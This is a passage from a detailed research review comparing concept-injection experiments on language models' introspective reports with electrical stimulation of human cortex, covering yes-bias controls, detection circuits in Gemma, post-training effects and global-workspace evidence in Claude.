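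These results show that the finished models do not say yes indiscriminately, but they don't rule out a bias that appears only when there is an injection. A vector that made "yes" more likely on every question would produce claims of detection on injected trials and none on control trials, just as real detection would. Sham trials in brain stimulation likewise can't show whether current makes a patient more willing to agree with the doctor.

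Macar and colleagues trained a vector that greatly improved Gemma's detection without adding false positives. The vector contains a general push towards "YES", which shows up in the middle layers. Pushing a model towards "yes" can therefore greatly change its reports on injected trials without visibly changing them on control trials.

Lindsey did ask Claude unrelated questions during injection, and it didn't say yes more often than usual. This is better evidence, but Sridharan objects that counting answers can hide a shift in the logits. Suppose L starts at −4 on the detection question and −10 on a control question about whether the Earth is flat, and an injection adds 3.5 to both. The chance of "yes" rises from 2 to 38 percent on the detection question and from 0.005 to 0.15 percent on the control. In 50 trials of each, an experimenter would see many claims of injected thoughts and almost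 certainly no claim that the Earth is flat. Lindsey's control rules out a bias strong enough to overturn obvious facts, but a smaller one could still affect a question on which the model is less certain.

### Can a bias name the right concept?

A bias towards answering "yes" doesn't explain how a model can name the injected word, such as "bread". Sridharan argues that the vector directly makes the model more likely to write that word, an effect he calls concept leakage. In the usual experiment, the injection continues while the model writes its reply, so once the model has said that it detects a thought, the vector makes "bread" a likely next noun.

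He tested it by asking whether the model detected a thought about a particular concept, such as "oceans", after injecting either that concept or a very different one, such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models answered yes significantly more readily when the concepts matched. This is good evidence that their answers did not depend on the content of the injection. It is weaker evidence against detection, since a model that detected a disturbance but could not identify it would also answer yes in both cases. Lederman and Mahowald describe detection in their models as content-agnostic for similar reasons.

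A researcher behind *Latent Introspection* replied to Sridharan that leaving the injection on during the answer adds noise and makes leakage possible. That team injects the concept only while the model reads an earlier part of the conversation. If the model still names the concept afterwards, it must be drawing on what it stored during the injection. This is a strong reply to the leakage objection, but a weaker one to the objection that injection only biases the model towards "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* also confined the injection to one sentence and still found equal shifts on both kinds of question.

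### Macar and colleagues' evidence from inside Gemma

Macar and colleagues tested the bias explanation in a specific form. Perhaps Gemma's activations have one direction that promotes affirmative answers, and the model "detects" the concepts whose vectors happen to point that way. They identified the direction that best separates the average detected concept from the average undetected one, and divided every concept vector into a part along that direction and a remainder. Then they swapped parts between the two groups:

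| Concepts | Original vector | After swapping the part along the direction | After swapping the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Seldom detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both swaps had similar effects. If the single direction explained everything, the first swap would have exchanged the two detection rates and the second would have done nothing.

Their second test uses opposite vectors. If g is the direction that promotes "yes", a vector v pushes the answer by g · v. For two concepts A and B,

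g · (A − B) = −g · (B − A),

so only one of the two differences can push towards "yes". In 23.3 percent of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, Gemma reported an injection for both. For pairs of poorly detected concepts the figure was 3.2 percent. The team also removed the 200 features (recurring patterns of activity inside the model) that most directly promoted "yes", and this made no meaningful difference to detection.

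Together these results make it very unlikely that a simple push along one direction fully explains Gemma's results. A general loss of confidence is harder to exclude, because disturbances in opposite directions could both weaken a default "no". Some evidence counts against it, since longer vectors did not lead to more detection in Gemma and random vectors seldom produced reports in Claude Opus 4.1. But Macar and colleagues did not ask Gemma unrelated yes-or-no questions during injection, and Sridharan found that injection strongly weakened obvious "yes" answers in models including Gemma-27B.

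### Which layer profiles survive

| Profile | Does it survive the controls? |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers in Mistral 22B and Llama 3.1 8B | No. Control questions produce the same profile. |
| Localization and strength comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, best at layers 0 to 5 | Yes, as evidence that the model can compare positions and strengths. |
| Detection in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, highest at layer 30 | Doubtful. Injection also raises "yes" on some questions about other things. |
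| Detection in Gemma3-27B, highest in the middle layers | It survives the objection about a single "yes" direction, but not yet the one about lost confidence. |
| Detection and naming in Claude Opus 4.1, best about two-thirds of the way up | Probably, against a strong bias. A smaller one remains possible. |

Lederman and Mahowald checked their two models for a bias towards answering yes. Their control questions included factual questions and unrelated questions within the same story about injection, as well as questions about another model's thoughts and about having hands. At layer 30, Qwen answered yes more often about injected thoughts than about hands, so bias may not account for the whole peak, but the peak is higher than detection alone would make it.

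The profile for Claude Opus 4.1 is harder to judge because it combines detection with naming. If a bias towards "yes" is strongest after early injections and leakage of the concept word is strongest after late ones, together they could produce a peak in between. Lindsey's rule that the claim must come before the concept word doesn't exclude this, since a biased model would say yes first and then name the leaked concept. To see how much of the peak remains, researchers could repeat the test at every layer, switching off the injection before the reply and using control questions matched to the detection question's baseline.

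## What happens between the injected layer and the answer

Gemma3-27B detects injected concepts best when the vector is added in its middle layers, and a simple push towards "yes" can't fully explain why. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues traced the vector's effect through later layers. They found that features just after the injected layer respond to the vector and suppress later features that normally make the model answer "no". When this suppression is strong enough, the model reports an injection.

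### The layer that matters most

Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token on its own. The team tested the attention and MLP parts of the layers above the injection in two ways. In an ablation, they ran a trial with an injection but replaced one part's output with its average output from trials without an injection. If detection falls, the model needed that part to detect the injection. In patching, they copied one part's output from a trial with an injection into a trial without one. If the model then claims an injection, that output is enough to cause the claim.

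Ablating the MLP in layer 45 lowered detection from 39.0 to 24.2 percent, the largest drop for any part, and it was the only part whose patched output significantly raised detection. It was also the most important part when the vector was injected at layer 29 instead of layer 37. But about three-fifths of the detections remained after the ablation, so layer 45 is not the whole mechanism. Ablating a whole layer's attention had little effect. Attention layers seem to help carry the signal collectively, but their role remains unclear.

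### Evidence carriers and gates

An MLP's output mixes many patterns. To separate them, the team used transcoders, networks that approximate an MLP's output as a sum of features, each active on only some kinds of text.

They first looked for the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "No", which they call gates. The top-ranked gate is in layer 45. In ordinary text, it becomes active just before negative answers, such as the "No" that follows a customer's question about watermarks on photos. It is also active when the model is asked about injected thoughts but nothing has been injected. Adding either a concept vector or its reverse lowers the gate's activity, so a plot of activity against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

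A single feature can't compute this shape directly from the vector, because its activity can only rise or only fall along any one direction. Some earlier features must do part of the work. Macar and colleagues call these evidence carriers, and each becomes more active as the vector gets stronger in the direction it prefers. A toy circuit with two carriers shows how this works. If x is the injection strength, negative for a reversed vector, then

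c₁ = max(0, x),  c₂ = max(0, −x),

gate = max(0, 4 − c₁ − c₂).

Without an injection, the gate's activity is 4. At x = 3 or x = −3, one of the carriers has an activity of 3 and the gate falls to 1. Without the carriers, the gate would stay at 4 at any injection strength.

Gemma has hundreds of thousands of carriers, which together respond to a wide range of vectors. Some are specific to a subject, such as a geology feature that responds to "granite". Others normally respond to interjections and informal transitions in text. Carriers are most common in layer 38, directly above the usual injection layer, and the gates are in layers 45 to 61.

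The team tested both groups on 100 randomly chosen concepts, with ten trials each:

| Trial | Change | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With injection | Gates reset to their activity without an injection | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| With injection | About 441,000 carriers reset in the same way | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Without injection | Gates set to their activity during an injection | About 0% | Up to 25.1% |
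| Without injection | Carriers set to their activity during an injection | About 0% | About 10.5% |

In a separate test of the link between carriers and gates, the team removed the carriers that suppress the top gate, using six concepts at strength 4. The gate's activity roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Removing features with only weak links to the gate had almost no effect, so the increase was not caused by removing features in general. Two other gates behaved the same way.

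The first row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose the gates for pushing towards "No", so turning them back up was likely to produce more denials. Patching is more informative. Turning the gates down this way made Gemma claim an injection in up to a quarter of trials that had none, which is good evidence that the gates help control the answer.

These tests don't show that the gates are specific to injected thoughts. The top gate is active before many kinds of negative answers, so suppressing it might weaken "no" on other questions too. The circuit is therefore consistent with the suspicion that injection makes a model less sure of its answers in general. Recording the gates while Gemma answers an unrelated question during an injection would help settle this.

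### Concepts that Gemma never reports

Gemma detected "trees" in 97 percent of trials and "monuments" in none, yet removing the carriers raised the top gate's activity for both. The carriers had therefore responded to "monuments" too and partly suppressed the gate. Macar and colleagues conclude that detection fails when the suppression is too weak. But the correlation between this gate's activity and detection is only −0.228, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in detection. Other gates or something else must explain most of the differences between concepts.

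Detection also seems to depend on the kind of content. The team measured where ordinary prompts fall along the direction that separates detected from undetected concepts. Prompts about code, science and concrete objects fell towards the detected end, while those about abstract concepts or the model's own identity fell towards the undetected end. When the team blended the average undetected vector with the average detected one, detection followed an S-shaped curve as the blend changed, reaching 50 percent slightly beyond the average detected vector. The team suggests that strongly factual content stands out more when it appears out of context, which is plausible for a conversation about the model's inner states.

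### What the circuit explains about the layer profile

The circuit seems to occupy fixed layers in the model, since layer 45 mattered most for injections at both layer 29 and layer 37. This may explain why late injections do poorly. A vector added above layer 45 can't change the gates in layer 45 at the same token. It can still affect gates in higher layers, but there are fewer layers left for carriers to respond before those gates do. An injection after layer 55, for example, leaves only six layers.

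That late injections fail for this reason is an inference, because the team's interventions explain detection only at injection layers where it works. One test would be to inject at a late layer and set the layer-45 gates to the activity they have during a successful injection. If missing suppression is the problem, detection should recover, and the patch should increase it more than the same patch does without an injection.

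The explanation for early injections is more speculative. A vector added at layer 5 passes through more than 30 layers before it reaches the region where the team found most carriers. Those layers could cancel it or turn it into something that looks like ordinary context. Alternatively, a vector taken from an early layer may represent the concept poorly, in which case the model could fail to detect the concept even if later layers left the vector intact.

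Some evidence shows that layers transform injected vectors, but it doesn't show that this prevents detection. Macar and colleagues cite Rivera and Africa (2026), who trained models to detect injections and found that the vectors turned towards a shared direction as they passed through the layers. In that case the transformation seems to have helped. Llama 3.1 405B also detected injections best when they were made about a quarter of the way through its layers, so vectors injected early are not always lost. Nobody has shown that Llama has the same circuit as Gemma.

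### Separate mechanisms for naming the concept

Resetting the gates reduced detection by about three-quarters. When Gemma completed a reply that already claimed a detection, the same reset reduced correct naming by only a fifth, from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. Gemma can therefore still use information about the concept when the gates keep it from reporting a detection on its own. Resetting the carriers reduced correct naming more, by about a third, to 38.3 percent. This makes sense if many carriers respond to particular subjects.

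Naming an injected concept depends largely on later mechanisms, and a vector injected at a late layer can push the model towards the concept word without the model detecting the injection. Deciding whether an injection occurred takes more intermediate processing, which helps explain why detection and naming can work best at different layers.

The two mechanisms still overlap. For injections in the middle-to-late layers, Gemma more accurately named the concepts it detected more often, but earlier injections showed no such positive relation. The vector trained to improve detection also helped with naming, but over a narrower range of layers.

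### Training that makes detection reliable

The base version of Gemma can't tell injected trials from control trials. Its top gate shows a much weaker upside-down V, and no layer stands out when researchers ablate or patch its parts. The circuit therefore seems to develop during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Macar and colleagues looked for the responsible training stage in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published versions from several points in its training. After pre-training, OLMo went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example replies, and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The version after DPO was the first to detect injected concepts at a moderate rate with almost no false positives.

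The team then trained the fine-tuned version themselves on 5,000 of these pairs, changing one part of the method at a time. They scored each result by subtracting the false-positive rate from the detection rate:

| Further training | Score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| Another method that compares the two replies | +14.3 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected replies shuffled at random | +0.6 |
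| Imitating the preferred replies only | −13.5 |
| DPO with every preference reversed | −21.8 |

A negative score means that the model claims injections more often when there are none than when there are some. Since imitating the preferred replies didn't help, the comparison with worse replies seems to be what matters. The subject of the replies mattered less, since DPO still worked when the team left out any one kind of data, such as safety, code or science, and each kind alone also gave a positive score. Models can apparently acquire this ability without training on injected thoughts.

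How these comparisons produce gates is unknown. DPO explains only part of Gemma's score, because applying it to the base version gave at most +4.6, compared with +38.2 for the finished model. Detection also generally rises when researchers reduce a model's learned tendency to refuse.

The trained vector improves Gemma's detection of injections but not its self-knowledge in general. With the vector, Gemma disowned only 16.1 percent of the replies that someone else had written for it, compared with 36.3 percent without the vector. The vector seems to make Gemma more assertive, which helps it report an injection but also leads it to claim text it did not write.

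### An injection that Qwen registers but denies

*Latent Introspection* found signs of detection inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model that almost always answers "no". The researchers injected a concept across layers 21 to 42 while the model processed an opening message and a prewritten reply. They then removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. They started its answer with "The answer is" and recorded the probability that the next word would be "yes".

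The text was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from what the model had stored about the earlier tokens.

With the plain prompt, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. An experimenter who sampled 100 answers after injections would have about a 74 percent chance of never seeing a "yes".

The researchers used a method called the logit lens, which takes the running sum after an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This gives a probability of "yes" at every layer. Injected and control trials began to differ only around layer 48, several layers after the injected range ended. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent after an injection. It then fell sharply in the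 last two or three layers. The same general pattern appeared with other prompts.

The intermediate values are hard to interpret because the final step is meant to work on the finished sum. A "yes" at layer 60 doesn't necessarily mean that the model had reached that answer and later changed it. Information about the injection could also exist before layer 48 in a form that the final step can't translate into words. But the difference between injected and control trials is real information about the injection, and most of it is missing from the final answer.

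### The effect of a better prompt

Adding a document to the prompt recovered much of the signal. The document explained how a transformer can draw on its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper on Claude. With this document in the prompt, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8 percent to 39.9 percent.

The document must have changed how the injection affected the answer, not just made the model slightly more likely to say yes. With the plain prompt, the injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.5. The same increase from a baseline of 0.8 percent would give about 1.2 percent, or up to about 2 percent allowing for rounding in the reported figures. The observed figure was 39.9 percent. An equally long passage of filler text had only a minor effect with the same question.

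Injection moved the answers to obvious yes-or-no questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it moved answers to questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, these answers moved more than the answers about injected thoughts, so part of the effect may come from general uncertainty. Random vectors of the same length increased the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors.

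Accuracy also depended on the wording of the question, ranging from around chance to 84 percent across 24 prompts. Accuracy here is the average of the correct "yes" and correct "no" rates. The highest score came from asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", with filler text added. That question is easier because a model could answer it from the concept's lingering influence without detecting any intervention.

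The document that helped this model also helped Qwen2.5-72B, raising its accuracy on the direct question from about 55 percent without a document to 88.6 percent. But it lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, largely because Llama then claimed an injection in 97 percent of control trials. The signal weakened in the final layers of both models, as it did in the smaller Qwen.

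### What a denial can hide

The researchers also tested whether the hidden signal carried information about the concept. They gave the smaller Qwen a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and an option for no injection, and asked it for a number. Because the order changed, a lingering tendency to say "truth" would not by itself produce the right digit. They measured the result in bits, where 0 means guessing and 3.17 means identifying the nine concepts perfectly. Near the top of the model, the score was 0.61 bits with the plain prompt and 1.05 with the explanatory document.

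Despite these scores, the model could not identify every concept. With the document, it chose "programming" in 99.7 percent of the trials that injected that concept, but also in 43 percent of all trials. The result for "love" is better evidence that the model had information about the specific concept injected. It chose "love" in 38.9 percent of the trials that injected it, about eight times the overall rate for that answer. It almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

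The highest-scoring prompt reached 1.66 bits, although yes-or-no detection with that prompt was at chance. A model can therefore hold usable information about which concept was injected even when its yes-or-no answers don't indicate an injection.

But researchers may be able to read a lingering concept from the activations even if the model has no process for noticing the change, so finding the concept there doesn't show that the model detected it. *Latent Introspection* acknowledges this limit. The hidden "yes" is better evidence of detection because it concerns the question the researchers asked, but they did not establish that the model monitors its own states.

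The researchers also don't know why the signal weakens. Training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, such claims may be unlikely given the text it learned from, or the model may give a cautious "no" to unfamiliar questions. Gates like Gemma's are another possible cause, but the researchers did not look for them in Qwen. The locations match only partly, since Gemma's gates begin about 73 percent of the way up the layers and Qwen's signal falls in the last 5 percent.

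A model can therefore answer "no" because the vector never affected the relevant features, because it only partly suppressed the gates, as with "monuments" in Gemma, or because the signal faded just before the output. In a layer profile based on answers, all three count as failures. Recording the yes–no difference at every layer, alongside the final answer and matched control questions, would help tell them apart.

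## How far the cortical map and the layer profile can be compared

A silent site in the cortex and a language model's "no" look like the same result, because in both cases an experimenter changed the activity inside a system and no report of the change followed. This section therefore looks for a common pattern in the map of responsive sites and the profile of detection by layer. The comparison is an argument built from separate studies of brains and models, none of which set out to compare the two. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), by two founders of the neuronal workspace theory, does compare a language model's internal organization with the brain's, but it does not discuss elicitation rates or the layers at which models detect injected concepts.

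### Place and spread

A cortical site is a small patch of one area. Most connections between cortical areas run both ways, so current applied at the front of the brain can alter activity in visual cortex, which can then alter activity at the front. A layer in a language model is a stage that all information passes through on its way to later layers.

Because of this difference, we can be certain without running the experiment that detection will fail at some late layers. A vector added after the last layer has no later layer to register it. This can't explain why stimulating some cortical sites evokes no experience, because signals from those sites reach areas that send signals back.

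An injection also affects far more of the system than a pulse between two electrode contacts. It shifts the whole activation at one stage of processing, as if a surgeon could alter the activity of the entire cortex for an instant. The closest counterpart to a cortical site would be a small part of a layer, such as a single attention head (one of the parallel units that carry information between tokens). A map of heads, with a count of those that lead to a report when disturbed, would resemble the Stanford map more than a layer profile does.

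### Dose and content

In both procedures, stimulation or injection that is too strong disrupts the system itself. Fox and colleagues excluded after-discharges, and Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent replies, for much the same reason. Lindsey instead counts an incoherent reply as a failure, and Fox and colleagues have no equivalent rule.

Doses below the limit are hard to compare. An experimenter can calculate exactly how large an injected vector is relative to the activation it changes, but nobody can make the same calculation for a clinical stimulation pulse.

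The larger difference is that a clinical pulse carries no content that anyone chose, whereas a concept vector is made from the model's own response to the concept. A random vector is a better match for a pulse, but Claude Opus 4.1 seldom detected one, even at a very large magnitude. Meaningless current more often produces an experience in visual cortex because the cortex maps the visual field, so even a crude pulse picks out one place in it. A model's activations have no known layout of this kind, and a random vector usually adds a mixture that represents nothing in particular.

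Patterned stimulation of visual cortex comes closer to concept injection, because the experimenter decides beforehand what the person should see. In *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision in Sighted and Blind Humans*, Beauchamp and colleagues (2020) worked with people who had electrodes over visual cortex. Each electrode evokes a flash at a predictable place, so stimulating several in sequence traces a shape, like a finger tracing a letter on someone's palm. Sighted and blind participants recognized the letter shapes that the brain's map of the visual field predicted. Blind participants recognized up to 86 shapes per minute.

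Patterned stimulation provides a counterpart in the brain to a model identifying an injected concept. If the experimenter traces a Z and the person reports a Z, the report is correct in the same sense as a model's report of "bread" when "bread" was injected. But the letter enters through a map near the start of visual processing, which is more like changing the words a model reads than adding a concept halfway through its layers. The tasks also differ, since the participants had to recognize a shape, whereas the model must first say whether anyone interfered with it.

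Nobody can yet run the same experiment in lateral prefrontal cortex, because nobody knows which pattern of activity there would represent a Z or a face. When stimulating a prefrontal site evokes no experience, the reason may therefore be that the signal meant nothing to the rest of the brain. That explanation is much less plausible when Gemma3-27B fails to detect an injected "silk" vector, because the vector came from Gemma's own response to the word.

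### The question

A stimulated patient has to describe an experience, while a model has to judge a hypothesis that the prompt has just supplied.

Macar and colleagues also tried a prompt closer to the clinician's question. They gave the model no information about injections and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B both detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms with this prompt than with the original one. The models' better results therefore depend on being told about injections, a kind of hint that patients don't need.

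### Converting trials into an "ever detected" rate

One success is enough to make a cortical site responsive, so an elicitation rate can't be set beside a detection rate without converting one of them. An invented experiment shows how much this matters. An experimenter injects four concepts at one layer, with five trials at each of three strengths, and records the number of detections:

| Concept | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 6 |
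|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Bread | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Silk | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Karma | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The model detected 12 of 60 injections, or 20 percent. At the best strength it detected 9 of 20, or 45 percent, the kind of figure that studies of models usually put first. It detected three of the four concepts at least once, an "ever detected" rate of 75 percent. The Stanford team counted an effect only if it recurred on every repeat. Under that rule only one of the four concepts qualifies, "trees" at strength 4, and the rate is 25 percent.

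Gemma's real results spread out just as widely. At layer 37 and strength 4, its average detection rate was 38.2 percent. It never detected 63 of the 500 concepts in 100 trials each, so it detected the other 437 at least once:

437 / 500 = 87.4%.

Counting only the concepts that Gemma detected in at least 90 percent of trials lowers the rate to 55 of 500, or 11 percent. All three figures come from the same trials.

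These conversions treat each concept as a site. Comparing a layer profile with a cortical map treats each layer as a site instead, so one detection of any concept at any strength would make the whole layer responsive. Every layer that Lederman and Mahowald tested would count as responsive, because even the lowest detection rates, 3.6 percent in Qwen3-235B and 4.3 percent in Llama 3.1 405B, are above zero. The elicitation rate would be 100 percent, and the profile would show no differences between layers.

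An "ever detected" rate also grows with the number of tries. If each try has the same independent probability p of producing a report, the chance of at least one report in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At Stanford's false-report rate of 9.5 percent, five sham trials at one site would produce at least one false report about 39 percent of the time. A fair conversion of model data would therefore have to apply the Stanford rule about repeats.

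To convert from sites to trials instead, we would need to know how many times each site was stimulated. Suppose every contact in the visual network received four pulses of rising current, and the responsive contacts responded only to the last. The network's response rate would then be 51.7 percent by contact but about 13 percent by trial, which is well below Gemma's 38.2 percent. Whether the visual network or Gemma appears more responsive therefore depends on whether we count contacts or trials.

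### A workspace in the middle layers

Workspace theory describes a function, so a computer could in principle have a workspace. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues searched for one in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and started from what the model can report, looking for the directions in its activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

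Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ affects the final layer:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The average covers token positions in 1,000 text samples. Combining J(ℓ) with the model's last step gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary.

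Averaging across texts separates changes that make the model generally more likely to say a word from those that do so only in a particular text. If a small change raises the score of "spider" by 0.4 in one text and 0.2 in another, its average effect on "spider" is 0.3. If it raises the score of "spoon" by 0.5 in the first text and lowers it by 0.5 in the second, the average is zero, and the lens does not link the change to "spoon".

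Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, typically no more than 25 at a time. The J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations. Its contents look like a workspace only between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the layers, where the same concepts persist from token to token. In earlier layers, the words read from the activations are mostly noise, and in later layers they switch to whatever the model is about to write.

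The strongest evidence comes from swapping one concept for another. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify the animal as a spider without writing the word. Replacing the "spider" direction with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap redirected the answer to 70 percent of 50 two-step questions. The lens selects directions for their effect on later words, which partly builds in a link between the J-space and report, but does not guarantee that these directions also carry unspoken steps of reasoning.

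Workspace theory also requires many processes to be able to use the same content, and the evidence for this broadcasting is good for only some kinds of content. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in several prompts, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer at normal strength, and 101 at double strength. Swaps nearly always worked for countries, but those for numbers failed in all 48 cases at normal strength. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens finds the wrong directions for them.

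The boundary at 38 percent could be an artifact, because the lens may simply fail in layers far from the output. To check, the researchers gave the model a blend of two country names:

input = (1 − w) × (vector for country B) + w × (vector for country A).

The researchers measured the result without using the lens. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from country B to country A as w rose. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, it stayed close to B and then switched abruptly to A. This switch resembles the ignition that workspace theory describes. But by the middle of the band, the part of the activation outside the J-space had also settled on one country or the other, though less sharply. Settling on one interpretation is therefore not unique to the proposed workspace, and a deep network might sharpen its interpretations without any competition for limited capacity.

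Anthropic also invited outside comment, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. According to its introduction, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### Do models report injections through this workspace?

The best layers for detecting and naming concepts in Claude Opus 4.1 (about 67 percent of the way through) and Gemma3-27B (60 percent) fall inside the band. The best detection layers of Qwen3-235B (32 percent) and Llama 3.1 405B (24 percent) come before it. All four comparisons assume that the band lies at the same depth in every model, which nobody has established. The band also covers 54 percent of the layers, so two layers picked at random would both land in it 29 percent of the time. The overlap for Opus and Gemma is therefore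 weak evidence of a connection.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a more informative experiment within Sonnet 4.5. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and injected the direction for one word while it read the user's message. They then checked how highly the model ranked that word at the point in its reply where it named the thought. When they injected "lightning", the model named lightning at that point and had not used the word earlier in the reply.

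They next made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of a typical vector's variance. When all the vectors were scaled to the same length, the J-space part made the model name the concept almost as often as a pure word direction did. The remainder rarely did so, even at several times the strength. They also switched off the 1 percent of attention heads in the band that best relay J-space content between tokens. The model then reported the injected concept 9 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. Switching off random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate.

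These results are strong evidence that Sonnet 4.5 names injected concepts through the J-space. They are much weaker evidence about detection, because the experiments measured which word the model chose for the thought. In Gemma, detection and naming depend on largely separate mechanisms.

In Gemma, Macar and colleagues found that a concept's position along the direction separating detected from undetected concepts correlates at 0.605 with how verbalizable the concept is. But that position explains only about 31 percent of the variation in detection between concepts. A direct test of whether detection depends on verbalizable content would inject the J-space part of each vector and the remainder separately, repeating the yes-or-no question each time along with the control questions that expose a bias towards "yes".

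A workspace is probably not enough for detection. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space already exists in a base model, before post-training. If the base version of Gemma has one too, something else must explain why it cannot tell injected trials from control trials.

### Do early layers match sensory cortex and late layers prefrontal cortex?

A simple mapping would pair a model's first layers with sensory cortex and its last layers with prefrontal cortex. Both sequences seem to run from raw input towards abstraction, and reports would become rarer along both. Gurnee and colleagues call the first third of the layers "sensory".

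Some observations fit a comparison between early layers and sensory cortex. Models seldom detect concepts injected in late layers. Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B detect concepts best when they are injected in the first third of the layers, though a bias towards answering "yes" may account for part of those peaks. Llama 3.1 8B is best at locating injections made in its first few layers. In the blended-country experiment, the early layers tracked the input closely, as one would expect of a sensory stage.

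The detection peaks in Opus and Gemma do not fit the comparison, because they come well past the middle layers. The last layers are also a poor match for prefrontal cortex. These layers determine the next word, which is why Gurnee and colleagues call them "motor" layers. Their nearest counterpart in the brain is motor cortex, where stimulation often has a noticeable effect.

The principal gradient predicts elicitation rates well, but it is a poor match for layer order because it does not order cortical areas by their stage in processing. It places motor cortex, one of the last stages before a movement, at the same end as sensory cortex. A more faithful mapping would pair the first layers with sensory cortex, the middle layers with association cortex and the last layers with motor cortex. The cortical rates would then predict many reports for concepts injected in the first and last layers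 and few for those injected in the middle, which is the reverse of what Gemma and Opus show.

A further experiment puts a function usually associated with prefrontal cortex in the first third of the workspace band. The researchers wrote descriptions that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. They asked Claude either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence did not describe. On 63 items that the model normally handled well both ways, they removed the direction for the implied word at one of two depths:

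| Depth of removal | Asked to name the implied word | Asked to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 38–54% | Almost no change | Failures rose about fivefold |
| 75–92% | Said the word less often | Said the word less often |

Claude thus needed the early representation of "France" to avoid saying "France", but not to say it. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the role of prefrontal cortex in suppressing a ready response. The analogy covers only one function, so it doesn't show that these layers correspond to prefrontal cortex in general, but it does make it harder to match prefrontal cortex to the model's final layers.

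The cortex and the model also seem to differ in where amplification is strongest. Fox and colleagues suspect that it favors disturbances in sensory areas. In Claude, the processing after each layer amplifies the J-space directions about tenfold within the workspace band, compared with random directions, but barely amplifies them before the band. If amplification helps a disturbance get reported, the best place for one would be the early sensory areas of the cortex but the middle layers of the model.

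### What silence means

Stimulating a cortical site or injecting a concept into a model can have an effect even when the person reports no experience or the model answers that it detects nothing. The experiments on Claude show that a narrow test can easily miss such an effect.

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, then swapped the direction for the true language with the direction for another, such as French. When asked to name the language of a Spanish passage, the model answered "French", and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could spot a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. An experimenter who looked only at the continuation would have concluded that the swap had no effect.

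A second experiment used the length of a line of text. Claude tracks this length to break lines in the right place, but no count appeared in the J-space while it was continuing a passage. Changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, a count appeared, and the same change shifted Claude's answer from 46 to 65.

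Both results support stimulating prefrontal cortex during a task. A resting patient may be like the model when it is only continuing a passage, in that nothing the patient is doing depends on the disturbed activity. Questioning a model can reveal hidden effects, but this can't show that silent cortical sites have them too.

Experimenters also have better ways to investigate why a model reports nothing than why a patient does. They can check whether the vector reached the later layers, whereas electrodes record only part of the brain's response. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they found a signal that faded just before the output. But a model's "no" partly reflects training on thousands of preferred and rejected answers, which changed what it claims, so its threshold for reporting can shift between versions of the same network. Patients also have thresholds, but they have not had this kind of training.

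### Would either theory count a language model as conscious?

For Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of something is the same as having that information in the workspace. They require a conscious machine to make selected information available for flexible use and to monitor itself. They think the J-space meets the first requirement and shows preliminary signs of the second, such as the word "damn" appearing in it after the model fails to suppress a thought.

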